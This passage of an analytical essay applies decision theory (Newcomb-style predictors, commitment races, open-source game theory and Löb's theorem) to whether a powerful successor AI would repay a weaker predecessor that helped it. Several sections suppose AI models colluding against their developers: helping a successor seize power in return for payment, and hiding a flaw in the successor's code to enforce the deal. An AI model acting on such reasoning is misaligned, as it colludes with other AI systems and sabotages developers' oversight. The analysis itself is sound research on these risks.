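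The results depend on a lemma. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a program will finish within some number of steps and output either 1 or 2. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program outputs 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program outputs 1, PA can prove this by tracing the program's run step by step.

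In the first model, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit, and the predictor searches PA proofs without a limit. The lemma lets the agent prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it finds a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It does not first find a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, because it would then take both boxes, the predictor would prove this and leave the box empty, and ZFC would be inconsistent. The agent therefore takes one box, and the predictor proves that it will.

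The second model swaps the two kinds of search. The agent can run the predictor and so prove in PA whether it fills the opaque box. If the box is filled, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, again from taking both. The predictor has a short ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

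| Model | Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Stronger axioms, limited search | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | Stronger axioms, limited search | Both boxes | $1,000 |

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea from Jessica Taylor, shows that the same failure occurs even with oracles, hypothetical devices that instantly answer questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program ever stops. The predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

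In the second model, however, the agent cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the prediction might be worthless, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. Adding an axiom to each system stating that the other is consistent would not help, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, two systems that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent.

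The second model also makes prediction too easy for CoCo-Q by assuming that it has stronger axioms than CoCo-R. There is no reason to expect this, and CoCo-R will have more computing power. If CoCo-R also has stronger axioms, CoCo-Q will probably find no proof of what CoCo-R will do. Leaving the box empty whenever the search fails does not help in that case either. CoCo-Q would instead need to make forecasts that have some chance of being wrong, as a logical inductor does.

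### Deciding before the simulation

The agent could avoid the loss by deciding before it simulates the predictor, but this is surprisingly hard for agents that search for proofs. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it has not finished by then, so the agent must decide within N steps. Suppose N is a huge number with no pattern to its digits. The predictor's code has to contain N, which takes about log N bits, and any proof about the game has to quote that code. An agent that checks every possible proof in order of length needs more than N steps to reach one that long, so it misses the deadline. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can succeed if N is enormous but has a short description, such as a stack of exponents. These results show that working out whether to stop early can itself take too long,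 but we can infer little from them about how quickly a real model could decide, because exhaustive search is so inefficient.

Demski's early policy selection, described in the previous section, uses a logical inductor instead of searching for proofs. The agent picks a policy on day f(n), the predictor makes its forecast on day g(n), and the agent acts on day n, with f(n) much smaller than g(n) and g(n) smaller than n. On day f(n) the agent has not yet worked out the prediction, but it has learned from similar problems that the box is full when the policy is to take one box, so it picks a one-box policy. The predictor can compute that policy by day g(n), so it fills the box, and the agent follows the policy on day n.

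For this to work, the agent has to try a random policy occasionally, or it might never discover that a neglected policy does well. It also has to add new policies to its list slowly, because when it compares many policies, it is likely to have overestimated the value of the one that looks best, and the inductor takes time to correct such errors.

The agent can still exploit how the predictor uses its forecast. In one of Demski's examples, the predictor fills the large box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can then take one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes the rest of the time. If the predictor instead fills the large box in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box. Each percentage point of probability that it takes both would gain it $10 on average from the small box and cost it $10,000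 from the large one. CoCo-Q would therefore do better to scale its help to its confidence than to give all of it above some threshold.

### How early the agent should decide

An agent gains nothing by settling its policy too late, but if it does so too early, it has to rely on poor beliefs. For illustration, suppose that CoCo-R thinks until day 1,000,000 and CoCo-Q can only think until day 1,000. Let f(n) be the day on which an agent that thinks until day n settles its policy. If f(n) is the square root of n rather than its logarithm, CoCo-R settles its policy on day 1,000, which is probably too late for CoCo-Q to take it into account.

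Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", partly because it depends on a careful choice of f. A slower-growing f handles more problems, because the agent chooses its policy earlier, when it has worked out fewer of the facts it should ignore. But the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the predictor could replace the coin toss with a hard calculation, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent using the method will pay if it can't do the calculation by day f(n).

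Commenters on Demski's post suggested ways around this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very start and decide then how to handle them. Demski answered that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo proposed adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also give more control to an earlier and sillier version of the agent. Demski, replying to Ngo, thought it better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore, because mistakes in either direction are serious. An agent that ignores too much could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could lose the benefits of cooperation.

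CoCo-R's developers, its training or CoCo-R itself would have to make this choice. The developers have little reason to fit the choice to CoCo-Q's abilities unless they want inherited promises to work, and doing so would also make repayments for scheming more likely. If CoCo-R chooses after learning that it was helped, it can pick a day late enough to include that fact. Demski's method also assumes that anyone can rerun the agent's early stage, so CoCo-Q would need CoCo-R's algorithm, or a good approximation to it, before the company has trained CoCo-R.

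Early policy selection also gets at least one problem wrong. In Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but a troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent is crossing only as a random experiment. The agent should cross, because deliberate crossings are safe. But if it starts out believing that crossing is bad, it crosses only when experimenting, and every experiment confirms the belief. Demski sketches an argument that even an agent with good initial beliefs ends up this way. If the agent could prove that crossing brings 0, it would never cross deliberately, so any crossing would be an experiment and would bring 0. If the agent can prove that this implication holds, then by Löb's theorem it can prove outright that crossing brings 0. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment, without having gone through it closely. The simpler case,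 where the agent starts with the bad belief, is enough to raise a concern about the deal, because a type of model that never honours deals would never get evidence of what honouring them brings.

### Whether the problem is fair

Some critics deny that the agent has made a mistake. They argue that the weak predictor might as well be a rock with an empty box attached. Since the agent's choice cannot affect the rock, they conclude that meeting one with an empty box instead of a full one is bad luck and not evidence about the agent's reasoning.

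But the predictor reached its conclusion by working out what a UDT agent with that much computing power would do. It would have reached a different conclusion about an agent that ignores what it learns from simulations, whereas a rock is the same whichever agent it faces. Still, some predictors must be too crude for an agent to influence in this way. Imagine a program with one instruction, "defect", and a note in the code that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Nobody should cooperate with that program in the hope of having influenced it. CoCo-Q's forecast is presumably somewhere between this program and a careful analysis of CoCo-R. If the forecast rests on a belief that all powerful models renege, it depends almost as little on CoCo-R as a rock would, even if CoCo-Q can give reasons for the belief.

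Chris_Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* makes the complaint more precise. No decision procedure can do well on every problem, since someone could set up a game that rewards only agents who pick the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how. When the predictor is weak, the prediction also depends on how the agent decides, so two agents that both take one box could receive different predictions if one reasons in a way too complex for the predictor to follow.

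Wei Dai replied that the problem captures something about real bargaining, and saw little purpose in excluding it when there was no sign that it was impossible to solve. Chris_Leong suspected that any theory which does well on such problems must do badly on others. Dai answered that an agent could identify which kind of problem it faces and then apply a suitable theory. This is a good answer if identifying the problem takes little effort. Armstrong's suggestion had difficulty with this step, because an agent with very early beliefs cannot tell what kind of problem it is in.

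Another reply under the same post describes a hypothetical long series of these games. In each one, both players have enough computing power to simulate all the earlier games, and the predictor is a logical inductor. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's code. The payoff then depends only on the policy, so the game meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness. This only works if the agent's earlier choices reliably predict its later ones.

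Whether the problem is fair makes no difference to CoCo-Q, which will withhold its help from a successor it expects to renege, even one that is reasoning correctly. Fairness matters to the narrower question of whether CoCo-R should regret being an agent that uses everything it can calculate.

### Predictors that learn from a record

A much stronger agent can also make a weak predictor wrong on purpose by running the predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. That a predictor is both far weaker than the agent and usually correct is therefore a substantial assumption.

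An agent that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects gains little. It gets $1,001,000 if the predictor expects it to take one box and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both, so a predictor that cannot tell what it will do can safely leave the box empty. CoCo-R, however, would gain from doing the opposite only when CoCo-Q expects it to honour the deal. CoCo-R therefore has to be an agent that leaves a weak predictor's forecast correct even when it could easily falsify it, and CoCo-Q has to be able to recognise that it is such an agent.

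A record of past choices might supply this evidence. Suppose the predictor ignores the agent's code and expects it to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the box next time, so it is worthwhile unless the agent values the next round at less than a thousandth of the present one. Even a CDT agent would take one box, because the choice now physically causes the later prediction, so no theory of logical dependence is needed. If the predictor instead analyses the code and ignores the agent's past choices, an agent that learns by trial and error will settle on taking both boxes.

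Suppose that in each round the predictor sees the agent's state and simulates it, but succeeds only if the agent runs no program that needs more compute than the predictor has. A learning agent can then discover that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. It can rely on this rule without a complete model of the predictor, and it learns to limit its own thinking because that keeps it predictable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* argues that CDT and EDT both fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, and an agent of this type doesn't commit to either picture.

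CoCo-R's difficulty is that it may play only once. CoCo-Q's record covers earlier models, none of which had taken power, and CoCo-R's choice can't change that record. Once in power, CoCo-R may not need any later predictor's help. Even in a long series, an agent that knows which round is the last will take both boxes in that round, because its choice can't affect any later prediction. A predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty in the last round. The agent then gains nothing later by taking only one box in the round before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round.

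An agent could instead practise on smaller imagined games, which Demski likens to earlier rounds of a repeated game. It could learn from them that it is sometimes better to decide early, where a weaker player can see the decision. If it learns this in time, it takes one box in the real game, but otherwise taking both is probably the best it can still do. CoCo-R would have to practise before it found the records of CoCo-Q's help, and CoCo-Q would have to expect that CoCo-R had done so.

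### Evidence that preserves a correlation and evidence that destroys it

An EDT agent has a reason to cooperate if its choice is evidence about what its partner does, even if it doesn't control a prediction. What the agent learns about its partner can change how much reason it has. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out which kinds of evidence change this in a predictable direction.

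Finnveden measures one agent's influence over another as a difference between two probabilities. Applied to the deal, CoCo-R's influence over CoCo-Q is

d = P(help | honour) − P(help | renege).

If CoCo-R thinks help is 75% likely given that it honours and 25% likely given that it reneges, d is 0.5. Suppose CoCo-R then investigates whether CoCo-Q reasons as it does. It thinks the answer is equally likely to be yes, which would raise d to 1, or no, which would lower d to 0. The investigation will change its estimate of d, but the average of the two possible values is still 0.5.

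This holds for any evidence e that is equally likely whether CoCo-R honours or reneges. The first term of d is the sum of P(e | honour) × P(help | honour, e) over the possible results of the investigation, and the second term is the matching sum for reneging. If P(e | honour) and P(e | renege) both equal P(e), then

d = Σ P(e) × [P(help | honour, e) − P(help | renege, e)],

which is the average of what d will be after the investigation. Evidence of this kind can show that a deal isn't worthwhile, but it doesn't undermine deals in general.

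Learning what CoCo-Q did has a different effect. Both probabilities become 1 if CoCo-R learns that CoCo-Q helped, and 0 if it learns that CoCo-Q didn't. The difference between them is 0 either way, so CoCo-R can tell in advance that finding out will eliminate its influence. Finnveden's own example is an agent estimating how much someone else could influence its choice. If the agent counts the choice it has already made as evidence, it will always conclude that nobody could. Finnveden guesses that such an agent can safely use any evidence except its own choice and the effects of that choice.

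Simulating CoCo-Q provides both kinds of evidence, since the early part of the run shows how CoCo-Q reasons and the end shows whether it helped. CoCo-R would have to stop the simulation before the end to keep its influence, and even then the records might reveal whether CoCo-Q helped.

Finnveden's result also assumes "no prediction", which excludes cases where one agent acts on a forecast of the other. Finnveden suspects that many more caveats would apply without this assumption, and notes that an agent in Newcomb's problem probably should care whether the predictor is accurate. CoCo-Q's help depends on a forecast, so the result covers only the part of the connection between the two models that comes from their reasoning alike.

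Losing influence over CoCo-Q does not remove every evidential reason to honour. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice, with no influence in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Carol, it is more likely that Bob will send money to Alice, so she pays $1 and gains an expected 0.5 × $3 = $1.50. Alice benefits from helping Carol, despite having no influence over her, because each of them helps the person who can influence them.

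CoCo-Q and CoCo-R do not form a circle like this. CoCo-Q may think its choice is evidence about what CoCo-R will do, but CoCo-R already knows what CoCo-Q did. Finnveden notes that an infinite line would also work. CoCo-R might expect to have a successor of its own, which will decide whether to honour a deal with CoCo-R. If that successor reasons as CoCo-R does, CoCo-R's honouring the deal with CoCo-Q is evidence that the successor will do the same for CoCo-R. This could make honouring the deal worthwhile even though CoCo-Q's help is already certain. But a model that knows it is the last in the line has no such reason, and its predecessor can foresee this. A successor that has taken power may also decide never to build anything it would have to trust.

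## A bargaining game that the weaker player wins, and commitment races

So far the repayment has been fixed, but in practice CoCo-Q would have to decide how much to ask for. A simple bargaining game suggests that it could ask for a lot, because a player can gain from being less capable than its opponent.

### Slepnev's number game

Soares and Fallenstein retell a game that Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the human.

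The human doesn't really know how UDT works, but has heard that such agents are very good at prediction. That is enough for the human to conclude that the agent will foresee whatever number the human writes and do best by writing what is left. So the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor earns less, and suggest that the human has a kind of "epistemic high ground".

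The discussion under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this game to Chicken. One commenter wrote that anyone who plays Chicken against God wins, because God foresees that they won't swerve and therefore has to swerve. A rock resting on the accelerator would win too. Another commenter objected that a rock wins only because it has nothing to lose. The human in the bargaining game has something to lose, but gets the same advantage by being predictable. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly observed that visibly giving up some of your options often helps you in bargaining. The human hasn't promised anything, but once the agent foresees the 9, the agent can no longer hope for a smaller number.

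Writing the greedier number can be the better choice even when the opponent is an imperfect predictor. In a smaller version of the game from the same post, the numbers run from 0 to 3, and only 1 and 2 are worth considering. Writing 1 earns $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, but nothing if the opponent also writes 2. If the opponent foresees the choice with probability p, writing 2 earns $2p on average, so it is better than writing 1 whenever p is above one half.

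### When the stronger player holds out for half

If the agent writes 5 whatever it foresees, a human who knows this can do no better than to write 5 too, and each gets $5. But a human who is unaware of this writes 9, the numbers add up to 14, and both get nothing.

Whether the agent does better by holding out therefore depends on how likely the human is to know its policy. Against a human who writes 9 by default, an agent that gives way always gets $1. An agent fixed on 5 gets $5 if the human has found out about its policy and nothing otherwise, so holding out is better if the human has more than a 1 in 5 chance of finding out. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the human relies on what they have heard about UDT agents in general. If one agent held out for 5 without the human knowing, the human would still write 9, and the agent would get nothing instead of $1.

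A softer policy wastes less. Yudkowsky has described how he would respond to someone who demands $6 of a $10 pot and threatens to leave both sides with nothing. If $5 is the fair share, he would give in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Applied to Slepnev's game, the rule gives these results:

| Human writes | Agent gives way with probability just under | Human expects just under | Agent expects about |
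|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 0.71 | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 0.63 | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 0.56 | $5 | $0.56 |

An agent with this policy still gets $5 from a human who knows about it, and it gets about 56 cents on average from one who doesn't. If the human's chance of finding out is above 1 in 10, the agent does better than one that always gives way.

### Why the advantage doesn't carry over to the deal

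CoCo-Q is in the human's position, so it might ask for nine-tenths of what its help is worth and expect CoCo-R to accept the remaining tenth.

The analogy fails at an important point, because CoCo-R chooses after it has been helped. The agent in Slepnev's game leaves room for the 9 because it would lose its own dollar by refusing, but CoCo-R loses nothing by refusing. A successor that simply makes the best choice for itself given what it sees will keep everything, so the same behavior that lets the human win the number game leaves CoCo-Q with nothing.

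CoCo-Q's demand is effective only because CoCo-Q could withhold its help, and it must decide whether to help based on a forecast of what CoCo-R will do. By the accuracy formula from the first section, a selfish successor has reason to adopt a policy of repaying nine-tenths only if that forecast is at least 91% accurate. Because CoCo-Q is the weaker model, its demand is easy to predict, but its forecasts are also less accurate, which limits how much it can sensibly ask for.

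CoCo-R has two reasons to settle its policy before it looks at the demand. A policy of honouring attracts help, and an upper limit on repayment discourages greedy demands. Unlike the agent in the number game, CoCo-R can also answer a greedy demand by paying only what it considers fair. If CoCo-Q asks for 9 and CoCo-R considers 5 fair, CoCo-R can pay 5. Nothing is wasted, and CoCo-Q gains nothing by asking for more. CoCo-Q has to expect this, though, or it might withhold help from a successor that would have paid a fair amount.

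Greed is a bigger problem when CoCo-Q makes a promise that CoCo-R will inherit, because CoCo-Q is bargaining with CoCo-R's resources. CoCo-Q may get more from the developers now by promising them more on CoCo-R's behalf, and it gives up nothing of its own. Developers who understand this should trust a modest promise more than a generous one.

### Commitment races

CoCo-Q and CoCo-R each benefit from committing first, CoCo-Q to its demand and CoCo-R to its limit. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents in this situation may race to commit, with potentially disastrous results.

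The argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect this to invite many more. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out the window wins.

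"First" refers to the order in which each agent learns things, much as in logical time, not to clock time. At each moment, an agent yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. CoCo-R can therefore be first if it settles its policy without considering CoCo-Q's demand and CoCo-Q predicts that policy.

Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains an advantage by committing sooner, so they are likely to commit while they still know too little. Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the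 limit, and they go to war when they meet many years later.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair split. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In Slepnev's game, both give each player $5. But if one player has no use for more than $6, the Nash solution is still $5 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that player $3.75 and the other $6.25. If each player insists on the definition that favours them, they ask for a total of $11.25 out of $10 and both get nothing.

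Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI may be able to bind itself just by altering its code and may have less reason than a person to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution could not be binding.

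### A predecessor that can no longer punish

A commitment race depends on what an agent loses by ignoring a commitment made before its own. In Chicken, a driver who ignores the other driver's commitment to go straight dies in the crash. CoCo-R faces a demand from CoCo-Q, which has already given its help and which the company may have retired. If CoCo-R were a coward of the kind Kokotajlo describes, it would give in to threats, but CoCo-Q can no longer make any, so CoCo-R would renege.

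CoCo-Q might try to leave a threat behind, for instance by hiding a flaw in CoCo-R's software that takes effect unless CoCo-R keeps its side of the deal. This would work only if CoCo-R, which is more capable and has strong reason to look for the flaw, failed to find it. The flaw would then enforce the deal by ordinary causal means, and CoCo-R would comply whatever its decision theory.

Any race between the two models therefore has to happen before CoCo-Q helps. CoCo-Q can gain from being a model that helps only in return for a large share, and CoCo-R can gain from being one that repays only a small share. If both succeed in this, CoCo-Q doesn't help and they miss out on a trade. That leaves each where it would have been without the other, which is much less serious than a crash.

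Commitment races with other agents might do more damage to the deal. If CoCo-R expects to bargain with rival AIs that can hurt it, it may commit early to a strict policy on demands, such as refusing any terms it did not itself agree to. Such a policy would also rule out repaying CoCo-Q.

There is also an old philosophical objection to inferring that an act is good because it follows from a good policy. Parfit discussed threats as well as promises in 1984, using a story about two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One of them always carries out his threats, and he uses a bomb to force the other to work for him. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes them pointless. One day the bomber forgets about this change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, knowing what will happen, and the bomb kills them both.

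Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. He applied the same reasoning to keeping a promise when doing so leaves one worse off. If he was right, CoCo-R could have had an excellent reason to become a model that honours deals and still have no reason to honour this deal. This conclusion is false under UDT, where an act is rational if and only if it belongs to the best policy.

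### Refusing to look until committed

Knight Lee (2025) argued in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that agents don't need to rush. An agent can deliberate for as long as it likes, provided it settles its commitments before it simulates the others and learns theirs, and before it has done so much thinking that the others no longer have enough computing power to simulate it.

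Two agents that commit without looking may still ask for too much between them. Lee's remedy is a graduated penalty. In one example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point more for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of destruction triggers a smaller one, and the two sides end up with 47% each. The second penalty is needed because, with only the first, a side could claim 70% at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who wanted only 30%.

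The same rules can be applied to larger claims. If both sides claim 50 + k per cent, each one's final share x satisfies

x = (50 − k) − ½(50 + k − x),

which gives x = 50 − 3k. Claims of 51% cost each side 3 points compared with an even split, while claims of 60% leave each with only 20%.

On 13 April 2025, Lee put the chance that this approach works at 75%. Three days later, Lee reported a potentially fatal flaw. Some opponents may have turned themselves into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum, such as "90% for me or nothing for either of us". An agent facing such a rock does better to take its 10%, so it seems sensible to make an exception to one's commitments and yield to any opponent that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. The exception doesn't encourage anyone who knows about it to become a rock, since it doesn't apply to them. But if agents generally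 make this exception, those who become rocks early, before they could know about it, benefit, and the race may start again. Lee still thought that the graduated penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

A commenter replied that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become one. If unfair bargainers often turned themselves into rocks, other agents would learn to refuse rocks' offers, and the tactic would stop working. Refusal deters the simpler agent only if that agent is influenced by what a more complex agent would do later. Lee first thought such influence impossible, then suggested that even a complex mind may decide using simpler algorithms that a weaker mind can imagine. The deal between CoCo-Q and CoCo-R depends on the same possibility.

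CoCo-R would have trouble refusing to look at what CoCo-Q does. Lee worried that an agent might accidentally imagine another agent too accurately, and a model trained on records of its predecessor hardly needs to imagine it. Refusing to look is also a commitment. A driver who plays Chicken blindfolded can't be intimidated when the other driver throws out the steering wheel, but has to rely on a prior guess about the other driver and may crash. CoCo-R risks less by settling its policy blind, because if it commits to returning help and then finds that CoCo-Q never gave any, it has no obligation.

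### Whether capable agents would race at all

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment get caught in commitment races. He expects sufficiently capable agents to behave in ways that give their opponents no reason to commit earlier, and his rule for answering a demand of $6 is an example. He is especially suspicious of arguments that conclude that the computationally weaker agent wins.

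Kokotajlo mostly agreed about rational agents, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build will be rational in this sense. Developers might design an AI to follow CDT or EDT, or the AI might commit itself early, before it knows better. Wei Dai doubted that a good solution necessarily exists, even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

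His rule works best when both sides have the same idea of what is fair. If one player thinks $5 each is fair and the other thinks it deserves $6, the first refuses the other's demand about one time in six, so on average they lose only a sixth of the pot. But a more aggressive player could adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, hoping that others will accept its standard. Yudkowsky justifies refusing some demands for $6 on the grounds that this shapes the other side's incentives, and the aggressive player could justify its punishments the same way.

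CoCo-Q and CoCo-R may find it easier than strangers would to agree on a repayment. If they learned about fairness from much the same training data, they could arrive at similar ideas of a reasonable amount without discussing it. CoCo-R would still need a reason to make the repayment.

### Using information or being hard to exploit

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that becoming updateless does not solve these problems. He held that agents face a trade-off between using information and keeping their strategic strength. He also doubted that an agent could know in general how early to choose its policy.

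In Chicken, a driver who plans to watch the other car and swerve only if it keeps going will never crash, if the plan works. But anyone who knows of the plan can win by going straight. A driver committed to going straight can't be exploited this way, but will crash into anyone with the same commitment. Soto thinks an agent faces the same choice, between responding and not responding, for every piece of information it might act on. It does not help to gather all the information first and then decide which parts to use. If that decision takes the information into account, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent might as well have ignored the information. Even wondering what the other driver will do is a rough form of simulation, and an agent might regret what it learns.

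Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and explained the trade-off as a choice about which information an agent's actions should depend on. The agent must choose using its starting beliefs, so two agents with different starting beliefs may make incompatible choices.

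Greater intelligence might not fix this. As a machine gets better at the board game Go, it becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks superintelligences bargaining with each other are like the machine playing its copy, because better ways of cooperating come with better ways of tricking the other side. Soto gives a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

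CoCo-R can't ignore everything it knows about CoCo-Q, because then it couldn't tell whether there was a deal or what the terms were. It needs a policy that uses those facts but disregards the fact that it no longer loses anything by reneging. For example, it might resolve to give back a fair share of any help that its predecessor gave expecting something in return. But CoCo-R would still have to judge what CoCo-Q expected, and by then it would benefit from deciding that CoCo-Q expected nothing.

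### Reopening a commitment

An agent that commits early may later think of something it had never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do then. In their main example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent that predicts her policy perfectly and responds in its own best interest. Alice gets −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves while the opponent goes straight, and 0 if she goes straight while the opponent swerves. She therefore commits to going straight, expecting the opponent to swerve.

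The opponent goes straight anyway. Alice realizes only then that some opponents might be "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is. A closed-minded agent would ignore this possibility and keep to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability p it should have given the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best given p. Alice loses 10p on average by going straight and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10.

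This makes her exploitable, because a normal opponent that foresees her reasoning can go straight just to make her think of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both follow the policy that is best according to its revised beliefs and avoid being exploited. They prefer that the agent follow that policy, even though doing so sometimes makes it exploitable.

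CoCo-R might similarly commit itself to honouring the deal and then realise that CoCo-Q could have been a model that helps regardless of what it expects in return. Let u be the probability, judged from the start, that a predecessor helps unconditionally, and assume that any other predecessor helps only if it correctly foresees repayment. If help is worth 10 to CoCo-R and repayment reduces that by 5, a policy of honouring the deal is worth 5 and one of reneging is worth 10u. An open-minded CoCo-R would renege if it decided that u should have been above one half.

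The successor isn't supposed to count the help it received as evidence about u. But it chooses u after receiving the help, when a high value would save it 5, and CoCo-Q might foresee that it will choose a high value. A closed-minded successor would be more dependable. Macé and colleagues add that a closed-minded policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, which would matter a lot to a forecaster as weak as CoCo-Q.

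### Demands locked into successors

Sometimes an AI might be able to bind its successor directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each does this before it can check what the other has done, the successors are stuck with demands that add up to 120%. Each AI could instead let its demand lapse if the two demands were incompatible, but a rival that knew this could exploit it by demanding more.

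DiGiovanni's approach uses safe Pareto improvements, which don't require the AIs to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs that would otherwise fight with doomsday weapons could keep their original demands but agree that, if the demands clash, they will fight without those weapons. An AI might still refuse such a change. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three obstacles: less destructive conflict may tempt the parties to demand more, a party may want to signal that it is aggressive, and the parties may favour different improvements.

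A similar device could save some trades between CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, even though they don't need protection from a destructive fight. CoCo-Q could ask for a large share, but fall back on offering limited help for a small repayment if it forecasts that CoCo-R would refuse the larger deal. It would have to guess which fallback CoCo-R would accept, because it couldn't ask. It also couldn't bind CoCo-R to either deal unless the company let it help build CoCo-R.

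## Programs that read each other's code, and what the weaker one must be able to check

So far CoCo-Q has had to guess what CoCo-R will do. Open-source game theory studies computer programs that read each other's source code before acting, so they have less need to guess. A weak program can sometimes prove that a much more powerful one will cooperate, but only if the powerful program's code makes this easy to prove.

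### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The usual test is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Defecting is better whatever the opponent does if the programs can't see each other, but if they can read each other's code, a program that defects may lose its opponent's cooperation.

The simplest program to use this is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither designer would gain by submitting a program that defects, because the other CliqueBot would then defect too. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect. CoCo-Q and CoCo-R are different programs, so they could not make a deal this way.

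*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this game. About 95% expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

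Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Their code implies that if either statement is provable, the other is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B", both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

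The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then C".

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can prove that C follows if Ψ is provable.
2. The system can also check its own proofs, so it can prove that Ψ is provable.
3. Putting these together, it can prove C.
4. Given how the programs work, C is true if it is provable.
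5. So if Ψ is provable, C is true. But that is what Ψ asserts, so these steps have proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ is provable, C is true.

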